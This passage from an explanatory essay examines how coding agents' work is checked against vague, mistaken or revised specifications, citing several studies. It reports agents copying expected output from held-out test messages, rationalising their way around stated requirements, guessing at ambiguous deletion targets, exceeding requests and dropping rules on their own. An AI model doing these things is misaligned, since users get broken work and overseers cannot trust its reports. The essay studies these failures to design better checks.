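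Withholding all feedback would avoid the problem, but agents need it to repair their work. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, telling the agent only whether a hidden grader had accepted its work raised success by 1 to 22 points. Naming the failing tests once helped as much as about three rounds of telling it to try again.

Splitting the checks into two sets works better. The agent gets detailed feedback from one set and never sees the other. The harness runs the held-back set at the end and reports the results only to the user. For the path function, the feedback set might include "../secret.txt" and the held-back set "photos/../../secret.txt". If the function passes the first check and fails the second, the agent has probably handled only the example it was shown and left the underlying fault in place.

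A check is no longer held out once the agent sees its result. *Rebuild Dossier* (2026), on agents that rebuild applications, found that the error message from a held-out test could reveal the exact text the test expected. An agent that reads the message can copy that text into its program. So if the user sends the work back after the final check, the next one should use new examples.

Real use is often the best check to hold back from the agent. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), agents wrote a version of make, a tool that builds software from source code. It passed all the agents' own tests, but at first it could build little more than a simple C program. Trying it on real software exposed missing features that took about another week to add and debug.

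### A fresh reading of the request

Held-back checks don't help if they are based on the same misreading of the specification as the work. If the weak planner had written ten tests and hidden nine, all ten could still have left out symlinks.

*Grounding AI Agents in Contracts* (2026) measured how much an agent's tests depend on its understanding of what the code should do. Agents first wrote a specification of how a piece of code should behave, then used it to write tests. Over 450 runs, the tests caught the bug 54.9% of the time when the specification included the rule that the code broke, but only 19.4% when it didn't. Part of that difference may be because subtle rules are harder both to write down and to test. Still, an agent is much less likely to test a rule that it left out of the specification.

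The verifier should read the request afresh and write its own list of requirements before it sees the agent's plan, tests or code. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) supports withholding the code. Models that wrote tests from a description of the intended behavior found more bugs than models that worked from the faulty code, and fewer of their tests accepted the faulty behavior as correct.

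The verifier can then compare its list with the agent's. For the path function, its list would have six requirements where the plan had one check, so the verifier could object before anyone ran the code. Zhang and colleagues used a similar method for repeated reviews. The reviewer had to list the requirements again from the task, then start by testing any that its earlier list had missed.

A made-up example shows what a second reading could add. Suppose a request has ten requirements, and each reader misses any given one with probability 0.2. One reader catches all ten with probability

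0.8¹⁰ = 0.11

If two readers miss things independently, they both miss a given requirement with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and their combined list is complete with probability

0.96¹⁰ = 0.66

That is the best case for unrelated errors. If both readers always miss the same things, the combined list is no better than either one, and Song's results suggest that even models from different developers share some of their misses. Using a different model and a fresh context helps because it makes the second reading less like the first. But two readers can still agree on a wrong interpretation, and comparing their lists won't reveal the mistake because the lists will match. Only the person who wrote the request can say whether both readers understood it correctly.

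## When the original specification is vague, wrong or out of date

Checking the work against the specification brings the agent's goal back in line with what the user wrote, but that may not be what the user wants. If two readers misunderstand a request in the same way, the user can point them to the line they misread, but that doesn't help when the request itself is vague, wrong or out of date.

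Some invented details show how this could happen with the path function. Suppose it serves files on a website.

- The function raises an error on every bad path, but the error message displays the server's folder layout to the stranger who sent it. The user never thought to forbid that.
- The site keeps its photos on a second disk and reaches them through a symlink in the main folder. The user asked for a function that rejects symlinks, so a function that meets the request blocks every photo.
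- Halfway through the run, the user decides that the site will run only on Linux, where drive letters are harmless, and drops that rule. A check against the original request would now refuse correct work.

### Requirements nobody wrote down

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares a benchmark's test results with the judgments of people who maintain the software. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, recruited four maintainers from three open-source projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 AI contributions, nearly all of which had passed the benchmark's tests, and decided whether they would accept each one. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written the code.

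The maintainers also reviewed 47 human contributions that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% counts as 50%. This adjustment reduced the average gap between the automated score and the lower approval rate from 34.9 to 24.2 percentage points.

Not all of that gap comes from unwritten requirements. The maintainers rejected some contributions for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which an issue report rarely spells out, though an agent can often work them out from nearby code. They rejected others because the code broke something else or didn't fix the reported problem. When the code didn't fix the reported problem, the tests had failed to catch a violation of something the user did write down. The agents also had only one attempt and no feedback, and the newest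 model was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR doesn't claim the gap is a fundamental limit on what agents can do.

The maintainers approved 68% of the changes that their own projects had already accepted, so whether a project accepts a change depends partly on who reviews it. Reading the request more carefully wouldn't be enough to determine what the project will accept.

When only the user knows the missing requirement, the agent can ask. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 software projects based on real freelance jobs, each worth at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request, could question a simulated client who knew the full requirements, and then had to build the software alone. GPT-5.6 Luna passed all the acceptance tests on 6% of projects when it couldn't ask, 49% when it could, and 75% when it had the full requirements from the start.

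The 6% figure exaggerates the problem, because the tests require a particular way of starting the software and particular outputs, which an agent often can't guess. The gap between 49% and 75% is harder to dismiss, since the instructions told the agent to ask about those same details. Even asking doesn't guarantee that an agent understands, because agents gave wrong answers on 3–6% of the initially hidden requirements that the client had fully explained to them, depending on the model.

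If nobody is available to answer questions, a model can fill gaps in the specification on its own, but the user may never see the choices it makes. Anthropic's planner, for example, turned one sentence into a 16-feature specification.

### What agents do with a vague request

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, measured how often agents guess when a request leaves out something they need. They took 69 routine jobs in running software, such as deleting an old branch of a code repository, and worded each request in 32 ways, making 2,208 requests. The wordings differed in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified its target, and how much damage a mistake could do. The clearest named the exact target, while the vaguest used phrases like "the old one" when several things fitted. Each job and its correct action stayed the same across the wordings,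 so any change in behavior came from the wording.

Five combinations of agent and model ran with confirmation prompts turned off. When an agent acted, it changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary 55.8–67.8% of the time. The paper's abstract gives that range as a share of all runs, but its results table shows a lower share, 27–46%, because the agents often took no action.

How precisely the request identified the target had the largest effect. When the request named the target exactly, 68% of the agents' actions were right and went no further than they should, compared with 9% when the description was vaguest. The possible damage had little effect on whether agents acted. They did so in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and 64.0% when it would affect a shared or live system.

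Whether agents asked clarifying questions depended on both the model and the harness. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked a question in 38–45% of runs and DeepSeek-v4 in under 2%. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 32% of runs in OpenAI's own harness but only 10.5% in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suggest that agents ask more readily if the harness gives them an explicit tool for it. Agents also asked more often when the target was less clear, but not consistently more often when the intended action was less clear. It is easier to form a specific question about an unclear target, such as "Which branch do you mean?", than about an unclear intended action.

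Most of these models are small, and the jobs ran in simplified copies of real systems, so the rates don't predict how often current agents cause accidents. But the checks described earlier would miss this failure. If a user asks an agent to delete "the old branch" and three branches are old, deleting any of them fits the wording. A verifier given the exact request could pass the work even if the user has lost a branch they needed.

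### Requirements that point the wrong way

A precise request can also mislead the agent. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark built from real changes to software projects. One task was to convert the entries in a table of contents to text. The instructions showed one space before the first vertical bar, but the hidden tests required two. An agent that checked its output against the instructions character by character would find no errors, but the output would still fail the tests.

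An automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. Codex-based agents examined these, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks broken. In a parallel review, software engineers marked 249 as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its earlier recommendation of the benchmark. Nobody reviewed the 445 unflagged tasks as closely, so the audit may have missed some faults.

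Only some of the faults lie in the specification. Some instructions leave out things the tests require, and others, like the spacing example, mislead the agent. In other tasks the tests are at fault because they require details nobody asked for or let incomplete work pass. OpenAI attributes these mismatches to the source of the tasks, where people wrote the descriptions for colleagues who could discuss them and wrote the tests to check one particular change.

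The audit doesn't settle whether one space or two was right. The two-space version matches the tests, but possibly nobody on the project cared about the difference. The audit also doesn't count cases like the photo folder, where a user clearly asks for something that would defeat their purpose. These cases are probably rarer than mismatched details, but they do more harm.

### Requirements the user has changed

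Users often change their minds once they see results. *GitHarness* (2026) distinguishes supplying missing information, adding requirements inspired by the results, and revising or withdrawing existing requirements. The agent then has to work out which requirements still apply, and it can't do that from the first message alone or the latest one alone.

*SpecPath* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Tracecat, an open-source project. The code had to raise an error if a required secret, such as a password, was missing, and return a default value or nothing if an optional secret was missing. One version of the request stated both rules at once. Another first asked for the old behavior, then replaced it with the same two rules. An agent that had succeeded with the first version kept some of the old behavior when given the second.

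Across five tasks, agents succeeded about 79% of the time whether they got the direct version or one of four equivalent histories. But in 35 of the 100 cases where an agent succeeded with the direct version, it failed with at least one of the others. That sounds like confusion about changed requirements, but chance could explain much of it. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every version will fail at least one of four with probability

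1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.34

Repeating the request unchanged led to more failures (19) than replacing a rule (8) or withdrawing one (13). So the study is better evidence that one success doesn't make an agent reliable than it is evidence that revisions confuse the agent.

Changes during the work seem to be harder. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) saved each agent's state partway through a coding task and continued from it twice, once undisturbed and once after a change. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 67% of the undisturbed continuations and 25% of the changed ones. Most of the changes affected the code, the tools or the evidence rather than the request, so this drop doesn't measure how agents handle new requirements. In the category closest to that, where a requirement or fact comes to light during the run, 13 of 17 systems scored zero on a measure that mainly counts success in both continuations.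 The best, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 16%.

Agents can also stop meeting old requirements when new ones arrive. *EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had agents work on the same code for 5–15 rounds of requests and, after each round, tested every requirement that still applied. By the fifth round, the overall pass rate had fallen to less than half its first-round level.

### What to hold the agent to

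Suppose the agent is halfway through writing the path function when it discovers the photo symlink. In one version of the problem, the symlink rule would do harm by blocking the photos. In the other, the request also requires an existing test to keep passing, and that test opens a photo through the link, so no function can meet both requirements. What the agent should do in each case depends on the standard it is held to.

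| The agent answers to | The rule is harmful | The rules conflict |
|---|---|---|
| The text | Blocks all symlinks and warns the user about the photos | Does the rest and ends the run as unfinished |
| What the user would want | Allows the photo link, blocks other symlinks and explains why | Does the same, and reports the job as done |
| The text, which only the user can change | Does the rest and asks whether to make an exception | Does the rest and asks which requirement to change |

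The best argument for following the specification as written is that the agent can't quietly weaken it. An agent's idea of what the user "really" wants is a target it has set for itself, and setting its own target is how the path function went wrong. Users may also have reasons for a narrow request that the agent can't see. Playtech.ro's *O singură propoziție a schimbat comportamentul Claude Code*, a news report on coding agents, mentions planned migrations and periods when nobody may change the live system. Following the specification as written is more reasonable if the agent also warns the user, but if the user is asleep when the agent installs the function, the photos still disappear from the site.

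The user wrote the list of bad paths to protect a working website, so an agent held to that purpose would keep the site working rather than follow a line of the list that would break it. A competent programmer would do the same. Agents have to use judgment anyway, because no request covers everything METR's maintainers cared about.

An agent's judgment of what the user would want may rest on false assumptions. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) describes agents that consider a way to meet a requirement, then choose one that doesn't, for a reason they find acceptable. For example, an agent might decide that symlinks are safe because only administrators can create them. If that is wrong, the function has a security hole that the user explicitly asked the agent to close. A verifier that also judges by the user's likely wishes may accept the same reasoning.

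If only the user can change the specification, the agent can still point out that a rule is bad, but it can't decide to ignore the rule. This takes time, because somebody has to answer. In an overnight run, the agent can finish everything that doesn't depend on the answer and leave one requirement open. A bigger weakness is that people approve requests without reading them. Ji and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. If the agent only asked to "relax the symlink rule", the user would probably approve that without reading it too, so the agent should explain that the exception keeps the photos online and makes everything on the second disk reachable through the link.

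Requiring the user's consent can also keep agents within the request. According to Playtech.ro, one study found that Claude Code went beyond the request in 17.1% of runs without a sentence in its instructions requiring consent, and in none of the runs with it.

The third position is the most convincing for anything the user wrote. It can't cover every detail the user left open, because an agent that asked about all of them would never finish. For those details, the agent has to go by the user's likely purpose, and it should list its important choices in the final report. It should still ask before making a choice that is hard to undo, such as which of three old branches to delete.

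### Telling a revision from drift

Goal drift also changes what the agent works towards, so a rule is needed to tell it from a legitimate revision. Wu and colleagues treat the requirements as a set that each message can change:

M_t = (M_{t−1} \ D_t) ∪ A_t

Here M_t is the set of requirements in force after message t, D_t contains those the user withdraws in that message, and A_t contains those the user adds. When the user drops the drive-letter rule, D_t contains that rule, A_t is empty, and the other five requirements for the path function stay in force.

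Now suppose the agent notices that the site runs on Linux and drops the rule itself. The user never withdrew the rule, so all six requirements still apply and the work should fail the final check, even though the code may be identical and the user might well have agreed. A change the agent makes alone, however sensible, is drift rather than a revision, which has to come from someone with the authority to make it.

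It needs to be clear who may change the specification. In Huang and colleagues' benchmark, every scenario specifies who may authorize an update and which requirements remain in force. On a real project, the user and one named colleague might have that authority. A comment in the code doesn't authorize a change, even if it is well reasoned, as the security comments in the payment-system experiment were.

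When the user changes the specification, the harness should also store the user's own message with the original request and protect it in the same way. If the user drops the drive-letter rule in conversation and a summary omits that message, a later session will find the rule in the stored request and put it back. It is worse if a session drops a rule the user still wants because an earlier agent wrongly noted that "the user agreed to drop this". A fresh session can't check that note without the user's message.

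Wu and colleagues propose a ledger that lists each requirement as active, superseded or canceled. They haven't tested whether it helps, and a ledger that the agent maintains could drift like any other summary. It would be safer if every canceled entry had to link to the message that canceled it, because a verifier could then look for canceled entries with no link.

A revision also makes earlier test results unreliable. In one of Huang and colleagues' scenarios, a collaborator added a feature to the web framework Django while GPT-5.6 Sol was fixing something else. The agent used the feature at first, then removed it while finishing the fix. All 39 original tests passed because they predated the feature. After a change, the harness needs to add checks for the new requirements and drop any that test a rule the user has withdrawn.
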